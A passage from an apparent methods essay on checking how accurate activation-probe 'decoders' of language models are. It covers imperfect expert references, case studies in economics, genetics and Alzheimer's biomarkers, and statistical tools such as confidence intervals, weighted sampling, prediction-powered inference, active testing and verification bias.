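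Investigators must also be free to answer "cannot tell". If the crew damages a valve while removing it and the form allows only yes or no, the investigators will guess, and readers will mistake the guess for a finding. In some fields, "cannot tell" is the usual answer. For example, a missense variant is a genetic change that swaps one building block of a protein for another, and *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* reports that around 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database, remain of uncertain significance. The checkers should publish the number of undecided cases and the decoder's readings for them, because these cases are probably harder than the rest.

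### When the experts are wrong

When two experts disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is wrong. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement rates of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing, where experts label satellite or aerial images.

Let a be the decoder's accuracy and e the experts' accuracy, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. The decoder and the experts agree if both are right, which has probability ae, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − e). Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. Therefore

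agreement = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e).

If the decoder and the experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of claims: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. Checkers who treated the experts' verdicts as the truth would underestimate the decoder's accuracy by eight percentage points. Even a perfect decoder would appear to be only 90% accurate.

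Checkers who know e can solve the formula for a:

a = (agreement + e − 1)/(2e − 1).

With 82% agreement and e = 0.9, this gives 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, the correct figure. They can estimate e from how often two equally good experts agree, which is e² + (1 − e)² if the experts' errors are also independent. Experts who agree on 75% of cases would each be about 85% accurate.

A second verdict also improves the reference. When two experts who are each 90% accurate agree, they are right about 99% of the time (0.81/0.82). The checkers can then spend the rest of their money on the 18% of cases where the experts disagree.

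An imperfect reference can make a good method look worse than it is. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* gives an example from 623 patient samples and five tests for the bacterium campylobacter. The traditional reference, growing the bacterium in a culture, misses some infections, so a better test that finds them appears to raise false alarms. The study instead estimated each test's accuracy from the pattern of results across all five. It estimated that two of the newer tests detected 98.5% and 97.2% of infections, both higher than comparison with culture alone had suggested.

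### Shared mistakes

A decoder and the experts it is compared with are unlikely to make independent errors, partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Language models also learn from what experts write, decoders often learn from labels that experts supply, and the inspectors may read the same maintenance log as the model.

Let s be the share of claims on which the decoder and the experts are both wrong. Whether or not the errors are independent,

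agreement = a + e − 1 + 2s.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) discusses this relation between agreement and error rates. If the decoder and the experts are each 90% accurate, agreement can range from 80%, when they share no mistakes, to 100%, when they share all of them. If they share half their mistakes, s = 0.05 and they agree on 90% of claims. Checkers who assumed independent errors and used the correction above would then calculate that the decoder is 100% accurate.

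Foody gives an extreme example, in which a classifier no better than a coin toss is compared with a reference that is right 70% of the time, and the classifier repeats all of the reference's errors. Here a = 0.5, e = 0.7 and s = 0.3, so the two agree on 80% of cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a less extreme example, in which the reference test detects only half the people who have the disease and the new test detects 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%, because most of the people it misses are also missed by the reference test and so aren't counted as having the disease.

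Shared mistakes can also make a worse decoder look better. Suppose ten of the 100 valves have corroded under their insulation. The engineers wrongly believe this cannot happen, but they are right about the other 90. A decoder that is right about all 100 valves would agree with the engineers on 90, while an evaluation simulator would repeat their mistake and agree with them on all 100. Anyone using this agreement to find a decoder more accurate than the engineers would therefore choose the wrong one.

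A second panel of engineers with the same belief would not expose the problem, and comparing the two panels would overestimate the accuracy of both. Suppose a misconception makes every expert wrong about one valve in ten, and each is independently right about 90% of the others. Their true accuracy is 81%. Any two of them agree on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 83.8% of valves. If we assumed their errors were independent, we would infer from this agreement that their accuracy was 91%.

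Statistical corrections do not solve this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several on simulated data, and all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated, a situation they were not designed for.

Evidence is better when neither the model nor the experts' usual beliefs could have influenced it. For example, measuring the wall of a valve is better than asking another engineer to reread the log, though it costs far more. The checkers can also secretly include cases with known answers, such as valves that a laboratory has corroded on purpose or flaws that a colleague has planted in a program. This measures the investigators' accuracy directly, but only on kinds of failure that somebody already knows how to produce.

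### Official statistics

Researchers have compared decoded content with costly outside evidence in economics, genetics and medicine. The three cases below used evidence that already existed for other purposes. None of the researchers convened a blind panel for the comparison or drew a random sample of claims to check.

In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill of the Bank of England tested whether a model's activations contain more accurate economic figures than its written answers. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the 4,096 activations at the 25th layer on the last token. They trained a linear model to predict the missing figure from these activations. The linear model works like a probe without the sigmoid function, because its output is a quantity rather than a probability.

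Government surveys and records supplied most of the answers for 3,142 US counties and for regions of Europe. Yahoo Finance supplied the accounts of 1,986 US companies. The researchers tested the decoder on each county after training it only on counties in other states, so it couldn't just copy the figure from a neighbouring county. They scored the estimates by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the true order.

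| Statistic | Decoder | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days late, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |

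The written answers were about as accurate as the decoder's on familiar statistics and usually much less accurate on obscure ones. With only 50 labeled examples, the decoder already beat the written answers on nearly all the statistics. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer but was not consistently more accurate than its base model. A decoder trained on that base model beat both on most statistics.

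These results show that the figures can be estimated from the activations, but they are weaker evidence that the model holds a belief about each figure. Buckmann and colleagues also tried a prompt that named only the county or company, without the statistic. For most of the company figures, the decoder did equally well with this prompt. It may therefore have learned from its labels how assets vary with a company's industry and fame, much as a probe can learn which supplier's valves corrode.

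Another experiment limits this explanation by withholding every correct figure for the statistic under test. Decoders trained only on other statistics usually did worse than the model's written answers. When the researchers added those answers to the training data as rough labels, the new decoder beat the answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. Correct labels for the tested statistic can't explain that gain, though some of it could come from smoothing out random errors in the answers.

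The researchers used all the counties and companies for which they had data. For a statistic that covers every county, this is better than a random sample. The mortgage data were much less complete, and no state had figures for 50 or more counties, so the 0.71 describes only the counties with published data. The tests also cover only statistics that somebody decided to collect.

In one application, they trained the decoder on state figures and used it to estimate county figures, which would be useful where no county figures exist. They acknowledge that they can't test the method there. Where county figures did exist, the decoder beat the written answers on most statistics, but the Llama decoder did worse than random guessing on population, which nobody could have detected without the county figures.

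### Genetic variants

In *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues decoded whether changes to human DNA cause disease. They used Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA from all domains of life. They ran the normal and altered versions of each sequence through the model, then trained a covariance probe on the difference between the activations to classify the variant as harmful or harmless.

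The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 against ClinVar's classifications of 839,000 variants that change a single letter of DNA. It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, even though it was trained on none. Both scores are very high, but they combine easy and hard cases. Variants that cut a protein short are usually harmful, and those that leave it unchanged are usually harmless, so a method can rank many harmful variants above harmless ones from the type of variant alone.

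A probe can also gain from seeing other variants of the same gene in training. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, describes a test that prevents this, using a different probe on a protein model. Its 12,565 test variants shared no protein or group of related proteins with the training data, and the probe's AUROC was 0.948. Because the probe is different and the test covers only missense variants, the gap between 0.997 and 0.948 doesn't measure leakage, but 0.948 is probably a better guide to how well such methods do on unfamiliar proteins.

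The checked variants are far from a random sample, because they are the ones that somebody managed to classify. About 2 million of the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar are of uncertain significance, yet the published dataset, *EVEE* (2026), includes scores for all 4,252,870. The labels also may not be fully independent of the probe. Clinical laboratories can count computational predictors' scores as evidence when they classify a variant, so a mistake that such predictors share could appear in both the label and the probe's output.

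Laboratory measurements are less prone to that problem. Pearce and colleagues report that the probe's predictions transfer to deep mutational scans of four genes, BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR. These experiments create large numbers of variants and measure what each one does. The four are well-known disease genes, not a random sample, but shared opinion is a less likely explanation for agreement with an experiment than for agreement with a database of classifications.

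The team also produced written explanations of how each variant might cause harm. According to Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, a language model graded the explanations for 154 variants at an average of 3.8 out of 5. Explanations written without Evo 2's predictions scored 2.8. All 154 variants had unusually well-supported ClinVar classifications, so they were probably among the easier cases. No human expert took part in the scoring, and Goodfire recommends expert review and experiments before anyone relies on the explanations.

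### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

In the medical case, researchers decoded a general hypothesis. Prima Mente, a company that develops AI models of biology, built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier using Pleiades's activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies investigated what the classifier relied on.

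Probes could recover both a fragment's methylation and its length from the activations. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

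The researchers then tested the hypothesis without Pleiades. They calculated 2,478 measures of fragment length from the blood samples of 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. They kept the 11 most consistently useful measures and fitted a simple classifier. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95) on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate group of patients and controls. A classifier based on methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79).

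Testing on a separate group was a good precaution, particularly after choosing 11 measures out of 2,478. But 25 people are too few to show how useful fragment length is, and the two intervals overlap so much that its advantage over methylation is uncertain. Both groups came from existing studies, not from a random sample of the people who might take such a test. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

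A larger trial could settle whether fragment length helps detect Alzheimer's. But it would check only one decoded claim, so even a clear success would be little evidence of how often the same method would be right about other diseases.

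## How many checks are needed, and how should they be chosen?

To judge a decoder on thousands of claims, the checkers need a representative sample. The simplest way to get one is to have a computer pick claims at random, with the same chance for each. The sample size they need depends on the precision they want and the rarity of the errors that worry them.

### A simple random sample

Suppose a crew inspects 100 valves, picked at random from several thousand, and the decoder was right about 90 of them. Its accuracy on the whole set is probably near 90%, but another random 100 could give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy for about 95% of samples.

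The textbook interval for a measured accuracy p on n checks is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), or 84% to 96% in this case. The formula breaks down when the decoder is nearly always right. After 100 correct answers out of 100, it gives 100% ± 0, as if no error were possible. For small samples of yes/no results, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval instead, based on extensive simulations:

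(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

- With 10 of 20 correct, the interval runs from 30% to 70%.
- With 90 of 100 correct, it runs from 83% to 94%.
- With 360 of 400 correct, it runs from 87% to 93%.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many checks. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the results, when there are fewer than 100 checks. In the simulations, these intervals were too narrow in almost every setting.

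The checkers should fix the number of checks in advance. If they stop as soon as the score looks good, they will tend to overestimate the decoder.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

If a decoder is wrong on a fraction x of claims, the chance that it passes all n independent checks is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for x gives the highest error rate consistent with a perfect record at 95% confidence. This rate is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

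| Checks, all correct | Highest error rate still open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the checkers find one error, they need about 4,740 checks in total, with no second error, to bring the limit back down to 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection was before interpreting a count of zero. If the checkers miss half of the decoder's errors, 100 checks that find no errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

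Severe errors are harder still, because the situations where they can occur are often rare themselves. Imagine that one valve in 1,000 is about to burst. A decoder that reports every valve as safe is 99.9% accurate. A random sample of 3,000 valves will contain about three dangerous ones, and even if the decoder identifies all three, it could still miss up to 63% of dangerous valves, because a decoder with that miss rate would identify all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten, the checkers would need to test it on 29 dangerous valves and find no misses, which would take about 29,000 random inspections.

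Kaur measures the same difficulty by how far a clean record should change someone's mind. Kaur's subject is harmful output from AI models, but the calculation applies to any rare error. If we initially think error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely, 520 clean trials reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If the two candidates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 520 trials reduce it to 7%. Clean records are therefore good evidence about common errors. But for errors rarer than about 1 in 70,000, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the true rate is twice the acceptable rate rather than equal to it.

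### Related questions count for less

These formulas treat every check as independent. But if the checkers resolve 300 questions about 30 accidents, 10 on each, a decoder that misreads how one accident began will probably get several of that accident's questions wrong.

Let r be the correlation between the decoder's results on two questions about the same event. It is 0 if success on one gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two results always match. An average of n independent results has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one result. With m questions per event, each result also overlaps with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective number of checks is therefore

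n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, the 300 questions give as much information as 300/5.5, or about 55, independent ones. If the decoder scores 90%, the textbook margin of error grows from ±3.4 percentage points to ±8.0. If it makes no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its error rate of over 5% instead of 1%. By the same formula, the 3,020 responses to 302 questions in the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues would give as much information as about 550 independent ones.

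Asking more questions about the same 30 accidents hardly helps, because at r = 0.5 the effective number cannot exceed 60. Spreading the original 300 questions over 150 accidents, two on each, would raise it to 200. Using more accidents can cost much more, though, since a crew that has already shut down a plant can inspect ten valves there for little more than the price of one.

The choice of what to count can decide whether a system passes. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation procedure produced no false signals on 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Counting each component separately under different conditions gives 54 cases and reduces the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components, which is the right choice if results for the same component tend to be similar. When checkers don't know r,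 they can do something similar by averaging the results for each event and treating the 30 averages as their data.

### Checking high-stakes cases more often

Most of the claims in a simple random sample will be ordinary ones. The checkers can examine more of the high-stakes claims without distorting the overall estimate if every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight each result by the inverse of that chance.

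Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are high-stakes and experts can check 100 claims in total. They draw 50 at random from the high-stakes claims and 50 from the other 900.

| | High-stakes | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 900 |
| Claims checked | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of selection | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| Weight | 2 | 18 |
| Errors found | 10 | 2 |
| Estimated errors in the group | 20 | 36 |

The weighted estimate is 56 errors in 1,000 claims, or 5.6%. Without the weights, the checkers would have reported 12 errors in 100 checks, or 12%, more than double the weighted rate. The weights work because a claim with a one-in-18 chance of selection counts 18 times if it is in the sample and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

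The disadvantage is extra variance. One more error among the ordinary claims would have raised the overall estimate by 1.8 percentage points. If the error rates in the table are right, that estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of the same size. But the standard error for the high-stakes claims falls from about 12 points to 4, because the checkers examined 50 of them instead of about 10. For most people who rely on the plant's safety, the better estimate for high-stakes claims is worth the slightly less precise overall estimate.

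Checkers who care only about the overall figure should divide their checks differently. The variance is lowest when each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results, a rule known as Neyman allocation. In the example, the rule gives about 18 high-stakes checks out of 100. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the rule to language models by grouping questions by how uncertain a smaller model is about them.

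Very small selection chances can make weighted estimates unreliable. If an ordinary claim had a one-in-500 chance of selection and turned out to be wrong, it would count as 500 errors, or half of all the claims. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in its tests of ways to estimate how often language models fail when failures are rare. Some weighted estimates were far too low because certain failures never appeared in the sample, while others were far too high because one such failure appeared once and dominated the result. Plain random sampling did not solve the problem, because with the same number of labels it found no failures at most of the failure rates studied. No weight can represent a claim that has no chance of selection, a problem the next section discusses.

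The claims also have to be drawn with the stated chances, so a computer should record each claim's chance of selection and then make the draw. An engineer who picks the valves that look interesting cannot say afterwards what chance the others had.

### Adding a cheap judge

Expert checks are expensive, but a language model can read the maintenance records and give a rough verdict on every claim at little cost. Its verdicts may be biased, so the checkers cannot simply average them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct the average using a small sample of expert checks.

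Suppose a judge of this kind rates 10,000 decoded claims and marks 92% as correct. Experts then check 200 of the claims, picked at random. On those 200, the judge marked 91% as correct, but the experts find that only 84% are. The judge is too generous by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is

92% − (91% − 84%) = 85%.

The same sum can be written as 84% + (92% − 91%). It starts with the experts' figure of 84% and adds one percentage point because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 claims were slightly harder than the rest. The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works, but the expert sample must be random and the judge must not have learned from those 200 claims. Any mistakes the experts make remain in the estimate.

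The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96√(v/n + w/N),

where n is the number of expert checks, N is the number of claims that the judge rated, v is the variance of the gap between judge and expert on a single claim, and w is the variance of the judge's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out v for yes/no verdicts as the share of claims on which judge and expert disagree, minus the square of the average gap. A judge can therefore have the same average bias and still be much less useful:

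| On the 200 expert checks | Errors in one direction | Errors in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrongly marks as correct | 14 | 20 |
| Judge wrongly marks as incorrect | 0 | 6 |
| Corrected estimate | 85% | 85% |
| Margin with the judge | ±3.6 points | ±4.9 points |
| Margin from the experts alone | ±5.1 points | ±5.1 points |

In the second case, the 10,000 extra verdicts barely narrow the interval. With an even worse judge, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from the expert checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's adjustment, here 92% − 91%, by a weight that depends on how well its verdicts track the experts'. For the second judge, the weight would be about 0.55, giving an estimate of 84.5% with a margin of ±4.6 points.

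With this refinement, the benefit depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo gives the effective number of expert checks as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

For the first judge, ρ² is 0.52 and the 200 checks are worth about 407. For the second, ρ² is 0.19 and they are worth about 245. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, abandoning it if ρ² is below 0.2, and collecting at least 30 human labels.

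The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with the experts. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data on 60 practice interviews, comparing two versions of an AI system that gives feedback. The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but the judge favoured longer answers and the better version wrote shorter ones. The judge's raw scores put the better version 0.08 points behind, on a scale of 25. Correcting them with 15 human ratings per version put it 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5 built into the data. Checkers who compare two decoders using raw scores could also rank them wrongly if one decoder produces claims in a style that the judge prefers.

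### Active testing

Unequal selection chances can also reduce the number of checks needed for the overall figure, if the checkers can guess where the errors are. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the right answers. They use it to estimate how badly the system under test will do on each case, then draw cases with chances proportional to that estimate. They can retrain the surrogate and update the chances after each answer. Because this method favors hard cases, a plain average would overstate the error, so they apply weights similar to those above, adjusted for drawing cases one at a time without replacement. They also give every case a minimum chance of selection to keep the weights from becoming very large.

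On image classification, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on a harder one. These results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used one network's own uncertainty to guide sampling, active testing did worse than random sampling. This suggests that checks should not be chosen by the decoder's own confidence, since the errors that matter most may be the ones it is confident about.

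*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made the method practical for language models by using a small surrogate model that learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no retraining. This typically reduced the error in the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The uncertainty was harder to measure, and the approximate 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. The method did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Expert mistakes could distort the estimate in the same way, particularly on a claim that has a large weight because its chance of selection was small.

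*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a judge that is cheap to run. The method subtracts the judge's prediction from each result and concentrates expert checks on cases where the judge is likely to be wrong. It outperformed earlier methods on image and tabular data, with narrower confidence intervals. Its worst-case variance still grows as the smallest chance of selecting a case for checking shrinks.

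The gains over a well-designed ordinary sample are less certain. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compared an active procedure with proportional stratified sampling, which divides cases into groups and samples each in proportion to its size. The active procedure did better for only four of 19 systems. One active method also kept to its budget of 250 labels on average but exceeded it in about 48% of runs, which is a problem when each label requires shutting down a production line. For a first spot-check, a stratified sample with extra high-stakes cases is probably the better choice because it is easier to run and explain.

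Active testing is designed to produce an accurate estimate, so checkers who want to find and fix as many errors as possible need a different method. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) draws this distinction and runs its extra tests on prompts likely to have failures that a first round missed. The errors found in such a search are useful for repairing a decoder, but their number is a poor guide to its accuracy unless the searchers also recorded each test's chance of being selected.

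### Choosing among decoders on the same checks

Checks lose value when researchers use them both to choose a decoder and to measure it. Suppose a team tests 50 decoders, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 100 claims. If their errors are unrelated, the best decoder will score between 88% and 89% on average, by luck. A Wilson interval for a score of 88% runs from 80.2% to 93.0%, which excludes the true accuracy of 80%. If the decoders make similar errors, the bias is smaller but still upward.

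A choice based on a few checks may also be poor. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small language model on 120 customer-support tickets, then simulated a developer who has only 20 of the tickets and picks the prompt that scores highest on them. In 43% of 5,000 random draws, that prompt was not the best on the full set.

Smaller decisions, such as moving a threshold or dropping a type of claim that the decoder handles badly, also use up the checks. Arawjo gives a similar warning about the cheap judge. Anyone who rewrites its prompt after looking at its disagreements with the experts has tuned it to those cases, so the correction will underestimate its bias.

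One remedy is to widen the margin of error to allow for the number of decoders. For 50 decoders, each with a true accuracy of 80%, the margin on 100 checks would grow from ±8 points to about ±13. It is usually better to choose a decoder on the first 100 claims, freeze it, and measure its accuracy on another 100 drawn at random from unused claims. The chosen decoder in the example would then score about 80%, with the original margin of ±8 points.

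New checks are expensive, so a team that can afford only 200 should draw all 200 at the start and keep the results of half of them sealed until it has chosen a decoder. If the team then changes the decoder in response to the sealed results, it needs new checks to measure the changed version.

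## How do the cases that get checked differ from those that do not?

A random draw gives a fair picture only of the claims that the checkers could have drawn. They leave many claims out, often for reasons connected to how difficult or important those claims are. In the chemical plant, there are six common reasons:

| Why nobody checks the claim | Example | What the checked claims are like instead |
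|---|---|---|
| The outcome is decades away | "This tank will empty within 30 years" | They concern failures that happen quickly |
| The check costs too much | "This buried pipe has thinned" | They concern parts that crews can easily reach |
| The check could do irreversible harm | "The outer wall would hold if the tank burst" | They concern failures that people can repair |
| The event is rare | "These four faults will occur together" | They concern common faults, which the model has often read about |
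| The outcome is vague | "Safety at this plant is getting worse" | They concern things that a gauge or a report can settle |
| Someone acts on the warning | "This valve will leak by December" | They include more of the warnings that operators ignored |

Several reasons can apply to one claim, as they do to the rare chain of failures that would empty the tank.

Skipping some checks distorts the decoder's measured accuracy only if the reason for skipping them is related to how well the decoder does. Suppose a crew skips 200 valves because the production line they are on has a large order to finish. Those valves are probably much like the others, so the decoder should do about as well on them. But if the crew skips valves because thick insulation covers them, engineers have probably also written less about those valves in the maintenance log. The model then has less evidence, and the decoder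 may do worse on the skipped valves.

Checkers can make a vague claim checkable by rewriting it, but the result then applies to the new claim. For example, they could replace "Safety at this plant is getting worse" with "this plant will have more overdue inspections in December than in June". The new claim could be true even if safety is not getting worse.

### Warnings that people act on

If a decoder predicts that a valve will leak by December and the operators replace it in June, the predicted leak cannot happen. The warning may have been correct, but the absence of a leak doesn't show whether it was.

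Suppose the decoder predicts leaks in 50 valves, and 40 of them would leak if the operators did nothing. The operators replace the 30 valves that have the most convincing warnings, 28 of which would have leaked. Of the 20 valves they leave in place, 12 leak.

- The decoder was right about 40 of 50 valves, or 80%.
- If the checkers drop the replaced valves, they calculate 12 of 20, or 60%.
- If they count every replaced valve as a false alarm, they calculate 12 of 50, or 24%.

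Examining the valves after removing them is a better solution than hiding the predictions from the operators, because nobody should hide a warning about a dangerous leak. The examination shows whether each valve was corroded, but engineers still have to judge whether it would have leaked by December.

In medicine, a prediction can also bring about the outcome that seems to confirm it. If doctors expect a comatose patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient's death does not show that they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), doctors limited treatment or another fatal condition intervened, so nobody could learn whether the patient would have regained consciousness. Three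 to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances if treatment had continued.

Shen and colleagues compared a neural network trained only on known outcomes with one also trained to match the experts' estimates. On patients with known outcomes, the networks had almost the same AUROC (0.882 and 0.884). On patients without known outcomes, the first network's probabilities differed from the experts' average by 0.410 and the second's by 0.053, a gap that could not be seen from the AUROC scores. Training to match the experts also made the Brier score on known outcomes much worse (0.407 against 0.116).

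Expert estimates can substitute for missing outcomes, but Shen and colleagues do not treat them as the truth and stress that the estimates are imperfect.

### Verification bias

A decoder's output can affect which claims get checked. Crews are more likely to open a valve that the decoder flags as corroded, just as doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after an abnormal scan. The resulting error in measured accuracy is called verification bias.

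Two measures show the effect of selective checking. Sensitivity is the share of corroded valves the decoder flags, and specificity is the share of sound valves it does not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 valves are corroded, and the decoder flags 80 of these and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Inspectors open all the flagged valves and a random tenth of the others.

| | Corroded | Sound | Valves opened |
|---|---|---|---|
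| Flagged | 80 | 90 | All 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 83 of 830 (2 corroded, 81 sound) |

Using only the opened valves, the inspectors would calculate:

- sensitivity = 80/(80 + 2) = 98%
- specificity = 81/(81 + 90) = 47%

The decoder seems to catch nearly all the corrosion while raising false alarms about half the sound valves. Both impressions are wrong, because the inspectors opened so few unflagged valves. Each of those 83 valves represents ten, so the inspectors should multiply the counts by ten:

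- sensitivity = 80/(80 + 20) = 80%
- specificity = 810/(810 + 90) = 90%

This is the inverse-chance weighting used earlier for high-stakes claims. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published it as a correction for medical tests. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* gives an equivalent description, in which researchers use the proportions among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients have the condition.

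Medical researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

The correction can be very imprecise when the decoder misses few cases. If the 83 unflagged valves had included one corroded valve instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%, and with three it would be 73%. About one random draw in eight would include no corroded valves, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%.

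Cronin and Vickers (2008) measured this instability in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They simulated 5,000 people taking a test with a true AUROC of 0.75 and verified about 10% of them, mostly those with high test results. Over 2,000 runs, the corrected AUROC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the 435 participants would have reduced it to 70%.

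Using different checks for flagged and unflagged claims causes a related error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. In the plant, inspectors might open the flagged valves but just reread the logs for the rest. If they found only 5 of the 20 corroded valves the decoder missed, the decoder's sensitivity would appear to be 80/85, or 94%.

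#### What the correction assumes

The weights are valid if the choice of which valves to open depends only on recorded information that the weights account for. In the example, inspectors opened valves according to whether the decoder flagged them, and otherwise at random. Statisticians call results that are missing in this way "missing at random".

Suppose instead that the inspectors pick the 83 unflagged valves that make an odd noise and find 10 of them corroded. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 100 missed corroded valves, when there are only 20, and a sensitivity of 44% instead of 80%. The inspectors could have weighted noisy and quiet valves separately if they had recorded the noise and also opened some quiet valves.

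Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no chance of being checked, because the weight is one divided by that chance, and dividing by zero is undefined. If regulations forbid opening valves on a pressurised line, the inspectors could open every other valve in the plant and still have no results for that line. They could assume that its valves resemble the others, but the checks would not support that assumption.

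### Selective labels

Inspectors who listen for odd noises use evidence that is missing from the records. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this situation in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The judge may have noticed something that isn't in the data, so released and detained defendants with identical records may pose different risks.

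*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) applies the point to AI systems for high-stakes decisions, where the evaluation data come from the human decisions that the system is meant to improve.

#### Using differences between decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human judges without guessing what detained defendants would have done. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

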